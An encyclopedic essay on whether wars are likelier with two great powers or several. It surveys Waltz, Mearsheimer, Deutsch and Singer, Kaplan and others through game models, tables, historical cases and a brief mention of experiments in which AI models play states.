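# Multipolarity and the likelihood of war: what theory, game models, history and AI agent experiments show

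## What polarity and the likelihood of war mean

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with one great power is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. Each great power, or pole, is so strong that every other state has to take it into account. Since the 1960s scholars have argued over whether war is likelier in a bipolar world, such as that of the Cold War, or in a multipolar one, such as Europe before 1914. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist at the centre of the dispute, argued that bipolar systems are safer. Others argued that multipolar systems are safer, and some have come to doubt that the number of great powers matters much.

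The effect of polarity on war is hard to isolate because other conditions always change along with the number of great powers. Adding a third power to two creates two more relationships in which a war could start. It also gives each of the original two a possible ally, a second state to watch, and the option of standing aside while its rivals fight. The shift from several great powers to two after 1945 coincided with the arrival of nuclear weapons, and no statistical method can fully separate their effects. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gives this as a reason for experiments in which AI models play the states, because in real conflicts the number of actors, their time horizons, communication channels and past dealings all vary at once.

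The phrase "war is more likely" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a war somewhere in the system is more likely, or that any given state is more ready to attack. Having more states in the system can make a war somewhere more likely while making each state less ready to attack.

### Poles and blocs

Polarity is easy to confuse with polarisation, which is how far states group themselves into opposed alliance blocs. In 1914 Europe had at least five great powers and two blocs, with Germany and Austria-Hungary in one and Britain, France and Russia in the other. People who blame the First World War on Europe's division into two blocs may be looking at the same facts as people who blame it on the number of great powers.

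In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman defines two kinds of bipolarity. A system is "power bipolar" when two hostile states are so much stronger than the rest that they can defend themselves without allies. It is "cluster bipolar" when nearly all states belong to two tight, mutually hostile camps, with few or none in between. Either condition can hold without the other, and Wayman finds all four combinations in Europe within about fifty years.

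| | Two hostile camps | Looser and cross-cutting ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Several great powers** | Second World War | After the First World War, before Hitler's rise |
| **Two great powers** | Early 1950s | Early 1970s |

In the Second World War, for instance, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another against Germany and its allies, so power was spread among several states even though nearly every important state had joined one of two sides. Some arguments about war concern how many strong states there are and others concern how they line up, so a study that measures blocs cannot settle a claim about the number of powers.

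"Multipolar" is a loose term. The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of officials and security experts, noted in its 2025 report that scholars usually use it for a system of at least four or five powers. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, treats a system of exactly three as a separate type, "tripolar", arguing that it has the tension of a two-power system but lacks the free choice of allies that a larger number of powers brings. Evidence about the effect of adding a third actor may therefore be of little use for predicting the effect of adding a fifth or sixth.

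### What counts as stability

Writers on polarity often ask which system is more "stable", but they do not all mean more peaceful. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer, who made the classic case for multipolarity in 1964, used the word to mean that the system keeps its essential features, no single nation comes to dominate, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. For a single state, they defined stability as the likelihood of staying independent without much risk of a war for survival. In later work that Motin cites, Waltz distinguished peace, the absence of war, from stability, the continued existence of the system's structure.

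The survival of an international system and peace among its great powers do not always go together. A coalition that fights a long war to stop a conqueror may save every great power in the system. When the Cold War ended, one of the two poles collapsed and the bipolar structure disappeared without a war between the superpowers. Bipolarity had therefore proved unstable in Waltz's later sense of the term, but stable if stability means the absence of major war.

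Unless a writer clearly means survival, stability is best read as the absence of major war, which still requires a threshold for what counts as major. Motin counts only "central wars", high-intensity conflicts that involve most of the great powers and may threaten the survival of at least one. This is sensible for ancient cases, where records of smaller wars are poor, but it leaves out wars between a great power and a small one, and limited wars between two great powers. A system could have many of those and still look peaceful on Motin's measure.

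### Three ways to measure the risk

Risk per system is the chance that at least one war begins somewhere in a given year, or in a given game in an experiment. The war rate is the share of observed years or games in which this happens. Risk per pair is the chance that two particular states fight each other. Risk per state is the chance that a particular state goes to war or, when the question is about its own choices, that it attacks. The attack rate is the share of individual actors that choose to attack.

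Two calculations connect these measures. The first is that N states form N(N−1)/2 pairs, since each state can pair with N−1 others and this counts every pair twice. The number of pairs therefore grows much faster than the number of states. Two states form one pair and three states form three, which is one reason Motin expects more war among three powers than between two.

The second concerns attacks. Suppose each of n actors attacks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none attacks is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one attack is 1−(1−p)^n. If p is 0.2, adding a third actor to a pair raises that chance from 36% to 49%, even though no actor has become more aggressive.

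| Actors | Pairs | Chance of at least one attack if each attacks with probability 0.2 | Attack probability per actor that would keep the total at 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 49% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 67% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 28 | 83% | 5.4% |

The last column shows how willing to attack each actor can be if a world with more actors is to be as peaceful overall as a world of two. In a world of three, each actor must be about a third less willing to attack than in a world of two. Anyone who argues that more powers make each state more cautious therefore has to estimate how much more cautious, because a small increase in caution will not offset the larger number of possible attackers.

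The formula assumes that each state decides independently whether to attack, but real states don't. If a common scare moves all of them together, so that either everyone attacks or nobody does, the chance of war is p regardless of the number of states. If one state's restraint depends on another's readiness to punish an attack, p itself changes with n. The formula is a benchmark for the war rate expected from the number of states alone, and a theory of polarity has to explain departures from it.

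In historical data, these measures can move in opposite directions. Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf, two economic historians, counted the pairs of countries in dispute in each year from 1870 to 2001. The yearly average rose from 6 before the First World War to 36 in the 1990s. Over the same span, the number of countries rose from 47 to 187, and the number of possible pairs from 1,081 to 17,391. By a rough calculation from those end points, total disputes rose sixfold and disputes per country rose by about half, from one for every eight countries to one for every five, but disputes per possible pair fell by more than half. Harrison and Wolf, quoted in The Journalist's Resource, concluded that the relative frequency of disputes had fallen back to the level of the 1870s or below, while the growing number of countries kept pushing the total up.

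Most of these countries are far too weak to be poles, and the count includes displays of force as well as actual uses of it. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, objected to including displays of force and found that interstate wars proper had become rarer. The measured trend depends as much on which events are counted as on the denominator.

### The security dilemma as a game

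Counting treats each actor's readiness to attack as given. Scholars usually start explaining that readiness with the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines as a situation in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make others less safe. Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its sea lanes open. The Germans knew that any navy able to do that could also cut off their trade and seize their colonies, whatever the British intended.

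The table shows the simplest version, in which two states, A and B, choose at the same time whether to attack or hold back. Each state ranks the outcomes from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and A's ranking is listed first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A attacks** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A does better by attacking (its first-ranked outcome instead of its second). If B attacks, A again does better by attacking (its third instead of its fourth). B faces the same choice, so both attack and get their third-ranked outcome, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Mutual attack is the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Chupilkin gives the AI players this ranking.

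Greed is part of the reason for war in that game, since each side would like to attack a passive neighbour. Jervis compares it with a second game, the Stag Hunt, which swaps the top two ranks, so each state likes peace best and a successful surprise attack second best. This game has two equilibria. If both states expect peace, both hold back, and if both expect war, both attack. Fear alone can therefore cause a war, even though neither state wants to exploit the other. Attacking first because one expects an attack is called pre-emption.

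If the four Stag Hunt outcomes are worth 3 for peace, 2 for attacking alone, 1 for mutual attack and 0 for being the passive victim, a state does better to hold back as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below one half. If there is a third state, and an attack by either of the others is enough to bring on the bad outcomes, the chance that at least one of them attacks must still be below one half, so the chance for each must be below about 29%. A level of suspicion that is harmless between two states can therefore lead three to war. Adding a state here raises the attack rate itself, which the simple counting formula holds fixed. However, this calculation leaves out anything a third state might do to protect a victim, and much of the argument over multipolarity is about that.

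Most rivals meet more than once, and repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the same scale, attacking alone is now worth 3 and peace is worth 2. If each side holds back until the other attacks, then attacks in every round afterwards, a surprise attack gains one point today and loses one point in each later round. When the chance of another round is always at least one half, the expected loss at least equals the gain, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Jervis concludes more generally that an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma behaves much like a Stag Hunt, in that cooperation is possible but depends on what each side expects.

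This restraint breaks down when players know which round is the last. Suppose both know there will be ten rounds. In the tenth they have no future to protect, so both attack. Both can foresee this, so holding back in the ninth round cannot prevent an attack in the tenth, and they attack in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Chupilkin's game differs slightly because the first attack ends it, but a player who expects an attack in round ten still has a reason to strike in round nine. All 80 of the two-player games in which the models knew the end point ended in war. States seldom know that a given year is the last of their rivalry, so a game with an unknown end point usually represents them better.

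### How many poles there are now

Scholars who agree on these definitions still disagree about how many poles there are today. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth count one. They argue that the United States has lost some of its lead over twenty years but remains safely in first place. In their response to critics, *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), they base this count on a definition of polarity as the distribution of the resources that states can use to pursue their aims. Military spending gives their view some support. According to the Munich Security Conference, the United States accounts for almost 40% of world defence spending, and China, in second place, spends less than half as much as the United States.

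Joshua Shifrinson, in a response on the Cato Institute's website, answers that poles have never needed to match the leading state. Austria-Hungary and Russia were backward by the standards of 1914, but everyone counts them as great powers. Lind (2024) supports this objection with data. She takes an agreed list of great powers from 1820 to 1990, checks which measures of national power identify them, and derives a threshold. Many of these powers had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's economic output, and the Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades with about 44% of American output at its peak. China is well above the threshold. Japan and Germany have the wealth but seem unlikely to build the forces, while India and Russia are close to the threshold on wealth but far below it on military spending. Lind therefore counts two poles, the United States and China, and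 *The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind 2025) repeats that count. Schweller (2026), in *A Meaningless but Stable Future*, also sees bipolarity, but an "unbalanced" one that coexists with an emerging multipolarity in particular regions.

Motin counts three great powers, adding Russia, and so does Mearsheimer (2026) in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, who dates the new multipolarity from 2017, according to the magazine India's World. Both require a great power to be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state, and to have nuclear forces that would survive a first strike. Rajesh Rajagopalan, one of the critics in *Correspondence* (2026), by Goddard, MacDonald and colleagues, replies that Russia's economy was about 7% the size of the American one in 2024, down from about 11% in 1991, and that its army has struggled in Ukraine. Russia also had its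 nuclear arsenal throughout the years that Mearsheimer calls unipolar, so the arsenal cannot explain why Russia would count as a great power only from 2017. This last point is hard to answer. Mearsheimer's answer rests on a 2019 assessment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that Russia could fight a major ground war with the West or China, but that assessment was made before the invasion of Ukraine tested Russia's ability to fight one.

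Public opinion is also divided on the world's polarity. In the Munich Security Conference's survey, about a third of respondents thought the United States was still dominant, another third saw a world led by the United States and China, and about a quarter saw room for other independent powers. Yet more than 80% on average called Russia a great power.

The same disagreement applies to historical cases. Motin reports that Schweller's earlier work counts three poles from 1936 through the Second World War: Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. Motin rejects this count, names France among the leading military powers of 1940, and calls the system multipolar. The count determines whether the largest war in history is evidence about tripolar or multipolar systems.

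## The case that two great powers are safer than several

Waltz made the classic argument for two powers in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), developed it in his book *Theory of International Politics* (1979), and restated it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). The argument starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state has to provide for its own safety, so the security dilemma can bring states into conflict even if none of them is power-hungry.

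Anarchy can explain why wars recur, but because it is constant, it cannot explain why some periods have fewer wars than others. Waltz explains that variation by the number of great powers, though he does not claim that this number explains any particular war. Both world wars began in a multipolar Europe, but historians have blamed the First on two closely matched coalitions and the Second on the failure to form a coalition in time. Waltz infers from such opposite explanations that part of the cause must lie in the structure of the system.

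### Two powers that cannot look away

Waltz argues that a bipolar world has no peripheries. Each of the two powers is the only state that can seriously threaten the other, so each watches the other everywhere and tends to count its rival's gain as its own loss. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could call Czechoslovakia a faraway country whose people the British knew nothing about. Waltz remarks that President Truman could hardly say the same of Korea in 1950, because no other state was strong enough to respond if the United States did not.

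Much of the early Cold War followed this pattern. Communist guerrillas in Greece prompted the Truman Doctrine, tighter Soviet control of Eastern Europe led to the Marshall Plan and NATO, and the plan for a West German government led to the Berlin blockade. Waltz finds these events reassuring, though many people would see them as evidence of danger. He reasons that a crisis happens only when one state resists a change that another is trying to make, and he worries more about periods when ambitions clash and nobody resists.

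Two very large powers also rely on their own arms more than on allies, which leaves them freer to choose their strategy. In 1914 Germany needed Austria-Hungary too much to abandon it, so Austria-Hungary could pull Germany into a war. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal without the agreement of their ally, the United States. The United States refused to support them and put financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because they needed American protection far more than it needed theirs. Waltz also argues that countries the size of a continent do less of their business abroad, so they have fewer economic quarrels and can leave each other alone. Liberal writers usually disagree and expect trade between rivals to help keep the peace.

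Waltz argues that two powers make less dangerous mistakes than several do. Two powers watch each other closely and tend to overreact. Several powers tend to miscalculate, because each can hope that a threat is aimed at someone else, or that someone else will deal with it. He considers miscalculation worse because it can let a challenge grow until it brings the great powers to war, whereas overreaction leads at most to some unneeded weapons and "possibly the fighting of limited wars". But the Korean War was limited in this sense, and it killed millions of people. Waltz's argument gives a reason to expect fewer major wars under bipolarity, but not fewer limited ones.

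The scope for miscalculation grows quickly with the number of powers. In a system of n great powers, a state that plans to attack another has to guess what the remaining n−2 will do. Each of them can help the attacker, help the victim or stay out. That makes 3^(n−2) possible line-ups: one with two great powers, three with three, and 27 with five. Most of the 27 would be far-fetched in any real crisis, but a leader who wants a war needs only one that is both favourable and believable. The German chancellor Bethmann Hollweg before the First World War, and Hitler before the Second, hoped that their opponents would not unite. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) still held that the relative strength of states and the cohesion of coalitions become harder to judge as the number of great powers grows. Defenders of multipolarity accept this but expect the uncertainty to make leaders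 cautious.

In Waltz's account of bipolarity, allies hardly affect the balance between two superpowers, so it is unclear why a superpower should respond to every disturbance in a small country. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, try to resolve this by arguing that a superpower should spend on a distant ally only in proportion to the power at stake, which is never much. They accept that Cold War leaders did not always do this, and they blame domestic politics and mistaken beliefs. That explanation conflicts with Waltz's, which treats the American reactions in Greece and Korea as a product of bipolarity itself.

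### More pairs, more imbalances, more errors

John Mearsheimer (1990) applied the argument to Europe as the Cold War was ending. In *Back to the Future*, he asked what would happen if American and Soviet forces both left the centre of the continent. He expected a system of five major powers (Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy) that would be much more prone to war than Europe had been since 1945, though probably less violent than in the first half of the century. The United States kept forces in Europe and NATO survived, so the full scenario never occurred.

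His simplest reason is that more powers form more pairs that can fight. He counts six serious rivalries in Europe before 1914, among five major and two minor powers, and thirteen before 1939, among five major and seven minor ones. These figures are weaker evidence about polarity than they seem. Europe had five major powers on both dates, so the number of poles cannot explain the increase. Six of the seven additional rivalries involved a minor power such as Czechoslovakia, Poland or Hungary. Rivalries also fell as a share of all possible pairs, from 6 in 21 to 13 in 66.

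Mearsheimer answers that two superpowers press small states into their blocs, which keeps those states from attacking one another. By his count, there were only two conflicts in Europe between 1945 and 1990, the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956 and the war between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus in 1974. Together they probably killed no more than 15,000 people, while the two world wars killed some 50 million Europeans. Both conflicts were between members of the same bloc, so the superpowers' control had limits.

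More great powers also make lopsided fights more common. Two states can combine against a third, or a strong state can bully a weak one while others stand by. Germany did both before the Second World War. It forced Austria and Czechoslovakia to give way in 1938, joined Poland and Hungary in partitioning Czechoslovakia, and then joined the Soviet Union against Poland. A coalition of the other powers could in principle have stopped this, but Mearsheimer gives several reasons such coalitions form late. The Soviet Union had no border with Czechoslovakia and could not easily reach it. Some states leave the burden to others, some hope their rivals will exhaust each other, and some do not realise that they are targets too. Even willing partners need time to negotiate, and an aggressor can strike before they finish.

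Mearsheimer mentions in a footnote that a system of exactly three great powers has a special weakness. If two of them combine, the third has no other great power to turn to. This can't happen when there are only two, because neither has another great power to join against its rival. The weaker of the two also has no strong ally to rely on, so it must build up its own forces. Mearsheimer expects this to keep the two closer to equal than the leading states of a multipolar system, where the second strongest may look for allies instead of arming.

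Mearsheimer adds to Waltz's point about errors that rivals need time to learn how far they can push each other. The superpowers went through several serious crises in the first fifteen years or so of the Cold War. Gradually they reached understandings about Berlin, reconnaissance satellites, encounters at sea and where each could station nuclear forces, and after 1963 Europe had no more East–West crises. When alliances shift, states' partners and enemies change, and the learning has to start again. If this is right, a rivalry between two powers is most dangerous when it is new. This matters if, as Lind believes, the United States and China are the poles of a new bipolar system.

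### Balanced and unbalanced multipolarity

Multipolar Europe also had long periods without a major war, from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. In the 1990 article, Mearsheimer attributes them to equality of power among states. He argues that the most important power ratio in any system is between the two strongest states. A state that can hope to defeat each of the others separately may try to dominate them all, as France did under Louis XIV and Napoleon and as Germany did in the twentieth century. For most of both periods, no European state had that advantage.

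In a later book, *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer turned this into a distinction between two kinds of multipolarity. A multipolar system is unbalanced if it contains a potential hegemon, a state with enough wealth and a strong enough army to have a real chance of dominating its region. Otherwise it is balanced. Mearsheimer ranks bipolarity as the most peaceful arrangement, followed by balanced multipolarity and then unbalanced multipolarity. A potential hegemon has more to gain from war than an ordinary great power does. Its neighbours also fear it more, and their efforts to contain it make it feel encircled.

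The distinction helps the theory fit European history. But if five great powers can produce either four decades of peace or a world war, their number explains less than Waltz's argument suggests, and the distribution of power among them explains more. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) describes the world as entering unbalanced multipolarity, yet finds little evidence that this is worse for American interests than the alternatives. That doesn't show that unbalanced multipolarity is as peaceful as the alternatives, because a country's interests can do well in a system with more wars if other countries fight them.

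### Two ways for alliances to fail

Waltz blames multipolarity both for states rushing to help their allies in 1914 and for states holding back in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory that can explain any policy and its opposite is no use for predicting what a particular state will do. They set out to explain when states should make each mistake.

They call the failure of 1914 chain-ganging, after prisoners chained together who all go over a cliff when one stumbles. Allies of roughly equal strength need each other too much to let one of them lose. Nor can any of them restrain a reckless partner by threatening to stay out, since the partner knows the threat is empty. They call the failure of the 1930s buck-passing, in which each state leaves another to resist a threat. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister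 that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead.

In their view, the outcome depends on whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attack looks easy, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners must join at once and in full strength. If defence looks strong, the ally can probably hold out alone, and even a victorious aggressor will be weakened by the war, so waiting seems safe. Neither failure should arise between two superpowers, because each can survive the loss of any ally and neither has an ally strong enough to face the other superpower in its place.

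| | 1914 | 1938–39 |
|---|---|---|
| **What most leaders believed** | A quick offensive could decide the war | Defenders could hold out for a long time |
| **What the fighting showed** | Defence was strong and the war dragged on | Armoured attacks could defeat a country in weeks |
| **What the continental allies did** | Joined at once and in full | Tried to let others bear the cost |
| **Germany's plan** | Defeat France, then Russia, in one war | Take isolated victims one at a time |

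Russia provides some of the best evidence for this theory. In 1910 Russian staff officers expected Germany to strike east first, but they refused to promise France an early offensive. Over the next few years they came to expect Germany to attack mainly in the west. That gave them a good excuse to wait, but they committed themselves more closely to France because they now feared that it would collapse quickly and leave Germany free to attack Russia. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before it had finished mobilising, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg. Stalin faced a similar choice in 1939 and stood aside. According to his successor Khrushchev, Stalin was surprised by how quickly France collapsed in 1940.

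French conduct in 1938 fits the theory less well. Czechoslovakia had 34 good divisions, and to conquer it Hitler would have had to commit most of his army, leaving eight divisions to face France from behind a line of fortifications that was only 5% complete. France still would not fight without Britain. Its chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking the German line would be another Somme, then told Chamberlain that a joint attack was sure to succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the wish to pass the buck was shaping French military estimates, whereas in their theory the estimates shape the policy. But they argue that fear of casualties alone cannot explain why France guaranteed Poland a year later, so French leaders must really have believed that they could hold Germany off with British help.

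The 1914 case is also in dispute. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) uses research on how allies restrain one another to argue that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the First World War. Christensen and Snyder's historical evidence consists of two wars, so their theory would be much weaker without this one. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, nevertheless applies the theory to American alliances in Asia and expects the rivalry between the United States and China to leave allies less room to hedge.

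The two failures affect different measures of risk. Chain-ganging mainly makes wars larger. One attack brings in every ally, so each state is more likely to end up at war even if none is more eager to start one. Buck-passing makes most states less willing to fight, which encourages the one that wants a war. A multipolar system can therefore have few attacks and still produce a major war. Christensen and Snyder also stress that leaders in both periods had misjudged the military balance, which suggests that better judgement could make multipolarity safer.

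### One long peace, with nuclear weapons

The case for bipolarity depends heavily on the Cold War, as Mearsheimer acknowledges. The European state system was multipolar from its beginnings until 1945, so it offers no earlier bipolar period for comparison. He finds no conclusive empirical study on either side and says his case rests mainly on deduction. The multipolar peace of 1871 to 1914 also lasted almost as long as the 45 years of peace after 1945. Mearsheimer replies that relations among the great powers worsened towards the end of that earlier peace, whereas the Cold War became steadier as it went on. The distinction is fair, but it compares one bipolar period with a handful of multipolar ones.

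Mearsheimer attributes the long peace to three conditions that appeared together after 1945: two great powers, rough military equality between them, and large nuclear arsenals on both sides. He calls their correlation with peace perfect. But all three were present throughout, so the correlation cannot show which of them kept the peace, and he admits he cannot state their relative importance precisely.

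Waltz also gave nuclear weapons much of the credit for the postwar peace. In the 1988 essay he still calls bipolarity a major reason for it, but finds it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone was enough, because the Americans and Soviets distrusted each other so deeply that in earlier times one crisis or another would probably have led to war. He argues that a state can sensibly start a conventional war if it thinks it will probably succeed, since it can hope to survive a defeat, but that it would have to be certain of success to attack a nuclear power, since retaliation could destroy it. Even the possibility of retaliation is therefore enough to deter an attack. Waltz concludes that the probability of major war among nuclear states "approaches zero".

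If that is true, it should hold for five nuclear powers almost as well as for two. Nuclear weapons also remove much of the danger that the case against multipolarity depends on. Mearsheimer notes that when each side can destroy the other, an unexpected addition to a coalition rarely changes the outcome, so misjudging who will join matters less. He still thought that even a well-managed spread of nuclear weapons in Europe would be more dangerous than the Cold War had been, although he recommended that Germany acquire a nuclear deterrent if the superpowers left.

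Waltz's position leaves bipolarity with a smaller role. He argues that even without the atom bomb, the two superpowers would have had strong reasons to avoid war, including the memory of 1939–45, the growing destructiveness of conventional weapons, and bipolarity itself. This is plausible but counterfactual. By 2000 Waltz was calling nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change in all of history in how states protect themselves, though one that leaves anarchy in place. He still regarded competition among several powers as more complicated than competition between two. Both views can be true, but complicated competition need not lead to war if every great power fears nuclear retaliation.

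### A declining power with only one rival

Dale Copeland objected in 1996 that a declining great power has more reason to attack in a bipolar system, because it faces one rival and has no third power to fear. A state that expects to be weaker in ten or twenty years may prefer to fight while it can still win. A settlement might suit both sides better than a war, but there is a commitment problem: the rising state cannot guarantee that it will honour the terms once it is stronger.

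Suppose that a declining power and its rival each have a strength of 100, and that the winner of a war between them would lose half its strength. If they are the only two powers, the winner is left with 50 and no competitor. If a third power of 100 stays out of the fighting, the winner is left with 50 and faces an undamaged state twice as strong. A declining power with several rivals therefore has to be much stronger than any one of them before an attack makes sense, while rough equality may be enough against a single rival.

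This contradicts Mearsheimer's view that two equal powers are the safest arrangement. He expects equality to deter because neither side can count on winning. In Copeland's theory, a declining power attacks despite poor odds because it expects them to get worse. Ancient history gives Copeland some support, since Sparta fought Athens, and Carthage fought Rome, in what look like bipolar systems. Mearsheimer sets these cases aside because the records are too sketchy for a proper comparison. That caution is reasonable, but it leaves defenders of bipolarity with little evidence besides the Cold War.

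Copeland's argument is weaker when an aggressor expects to defeat its rivals one at a time, as Hitler did. The third power in the example deters an attack because it keeps its strength and might use it against the winner, but such an aggressor has much less to fear from a state that stays out. The Soviet Union is a less convincing counterexample. It lost ground to its only real rival in the 1980s and did not attack, but it also had every reason to expect nuclear retaliation, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a declining power would do without nuclear weapons.

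## The case that several great powers are safer than two

Copeland's argument that a third power can restrain an attacker belongs to a much older European tradition of writing on the balance of power, which held that several great powers keep one another in check. Hans Morgenthau gave this view its best-known modern form in his textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948). When states can change partners freely, a would-be conqueror should meet a coalition stronger than itself. Morgenthau also expected leaders to be cautious because they cannot know in advance who will join whom.

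### How many powers a balance needs

Whether a coalition can outweigh an attacker depends partly on how many powers there are. Suppose all great powers are equally strong and every power not involved in the attack helps the victim.

| Great powers | One attacker against the rest | Two attackers against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 against 1 | not possible |
| 3 | 1 against 2 | 2 against 1 |
| 4 | 1 against 3 | 2 against 2 |
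| 5 | 1 against 4 | 2 against 3 |

Three powers are enough to outnumber a lone attacker, but it takes five to outnumber two attackers who work together. With three, any two can overpower the third, a weakness Mearsheimer mentions in his footnote. Motin expects three poles to be more warlike than two or several. The balance-of-power argument therefore favours five great powers over two, but it gives little support to three.

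Morton Kaplan, an American political scientist, turned the tradition into an explicit model in his 1957 book *System and Process in International Politics*. His "balance of power" system has at least five essential actors (roughly, great powers). Kaplan argues in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* (1961) that the system lasts only if alliances are short-term, based on interests and keep shifting. He gives the Congress of Vienna as an example. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France, which they had just defeated, against Russia and Prussia, their allies in that war.

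That alliance was possible only because the victors had not destroyed France. Under one of Kaplan's rules for the system, states should "stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential national actor", since today's enemy may be a useful partner later. Kaplan assumes there will be wars, and the rule only limits how they end. He judges stability by whether the essential actors survive and keep their aims limited, so a system with frequent wars could still count as stable. His model supports the claim that several powers preserve one another more strongly than the claim that they keep the peace.

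The economist Kenneth Boulding complained in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, his review of the book when it was new, that Kaplan never explained how states come to accept the rules or what makes an actor essential. Poland was evidently not essential in the eighteenth century, since the balance among the great powers survived after Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of it among themselves by 1795.

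Boulding's question about the rules is hard to answer because no authority enforces restraint. A state that could take more territory must be persuaded to hold back for the sake of alliances it may need later. By 1961 Kaplan conceded that no existing game model led to his conclusion. A computer would have had to work through every strategy and counterstrategy for every way of dividing the spoils. He and two colleagues had instead designed a simplified game for human players, hoping that people would discard the least promising strategies, but they had not yet used it systematically.

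Kaplan also accepted that there might be no best strategy. In that case, past balances would have rested on custom or on false ideas about what served each state, and a leader who saw this could have upset them. History could not easily settle the question, because the theory lacked clear tests of what counts as balancing. In the 1930s, Britain rearmed under Stanley Baldwin and took some inadequate steps against Germany under Neville Chamberlain. Defenders and critics of the theory can disagree about whether this was balancing or a failure to balance. Kaplan warned that such flexibility could make the theory fit almost any set of facts.

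The argument from caution has a different weakness. Waltz expects the same uncertainty about coalitions to lead to more mistakes. Which effect is stronger depends on what an attacker would believe without the uncertainty. Uncertainty restrains a leader who would otherwise know that the victim stood alone, but it encourages one who would otherwise know that a coalition would form. Morgenthau's two claims are therefore in tension. If coalitions reliably form against conquerors, an attacker who is certain of this has more reason to hold back than one who is unsure.

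### Enemies on one issue, partners on another

The best-known modern case for multipolarity is Deutsch and Singer's *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). It starts from the traditional expectation that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two poles to many, and tries to explain why this should happen. The argument is mainly deductive and relies less on coalitions against a conqueror. Singer was still gathering data on the question when the paper appeared.

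Deutsch and Singer's first explanation is based on the number of pairs of states, which Motin uses to argue the opposite. They treat each additional pair as another opportunity for states to deal with each other, and many of those dealings are friendly. In a bipolar world, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, and each comes to see the other as simply the enemy. With more powers, a state's opponent on one issue may be its partner on the next, so it has a reason not to let any quarrel go too far. Political scientists call these overlapping relationships cross-cutting ties.

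Wayman gives examples from the Middle East. Egypt and Saudi Arabia fought each other in Yemen in the 1960s but shared an enemy in Israel. Saudi Arabia and the United States disagreed about Israel but both wanted to keep radical socialism out of the Arab world.

A small calculation suggests how much each extra power could add. Suppose every issue splits the powers into two camps, as evenly as possible, and every such split comes up equally often. Two powers are then always opponents. With three powers, any two are partners on a third of the issues. With five, split three against two, any two are partners on 40%. Most of the possible gain comes from adding the third power, so this argument favours a world of three powers more than the argument about coalitions does.

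But all of this depends on the camps changing. If the same two of three powers always side against the third, the third has no partners. The two blocs of 1914 left few cross-cutting ties among Europe's great powers. In Wayman's terms, Deutsch and Singer's first argument is about clusters of states and only indirectly about the number of strong states. Having more powers makes cross-cutting ties easier to form but does not guarantee them.

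Even when such ties exist, states can exploit them to ease one hostility while making another worse. Wayman points out that a state under pressure on one issue has a reason to inflame another issue that divides its opponents. Many Arabs disliked Soviet communism, so the Soviet Union won favour with militant Arabs by arming them against Israel. The Saudi monarchy could protect itself from Arab radicals by leading the funding of the struggle against Israel.

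Wayman also values states that stand between two hostile camps, because they can host talks or propose terms that neither side could accept from its enemy. France provided the meeting place in 1968, when the United States and North Vietnam agreed to negotiate in Paris. But the world had two superpowers then, so a state can play this role without being a pole.

### Limited attention

The second explanation is that governments have limited attention. Deutsch and Singer assume that a state must devote some minimum share of its foreign-policy attention to a rival before it moves towards armed conflict with that rival. Each additional independent actor reduces the share available for any one rival. More actors should therefore make conflict less likely and slow the kind of arms race that the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described, in which two states keep reacting to each other's weapons.

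The conclusion does not follow from limited attention alone, as a calculation that Deutsch and Singer do not make brings out. Suppose each of N powers divides its attention equally among the others. Each rival then gets a share of 1/(N−1). If the risk of war in a pair is proportional to that share, the total risk is the number of pairs times the share:

N(N−1)/2 × 1/(N−1) = N/2

The total rises with every power added. If the risk instead grows with the square of the attention, so that half the attention brings a quarter of the risk, the total is:

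N(N−1)/2 × 1/(N−1)² = N/(2(N−1))

This falls as N rises. The table sets the risk in a two-power world at 1. "Total risk" adds up the risks of all the pairs, so it is closer to an expected number of wars than to the chance of at least one.

| Great powers | Attention to each rival | Total risk if proportional to attention | Total risk if it grows with the square | Risk per state if it grows with the square |
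|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
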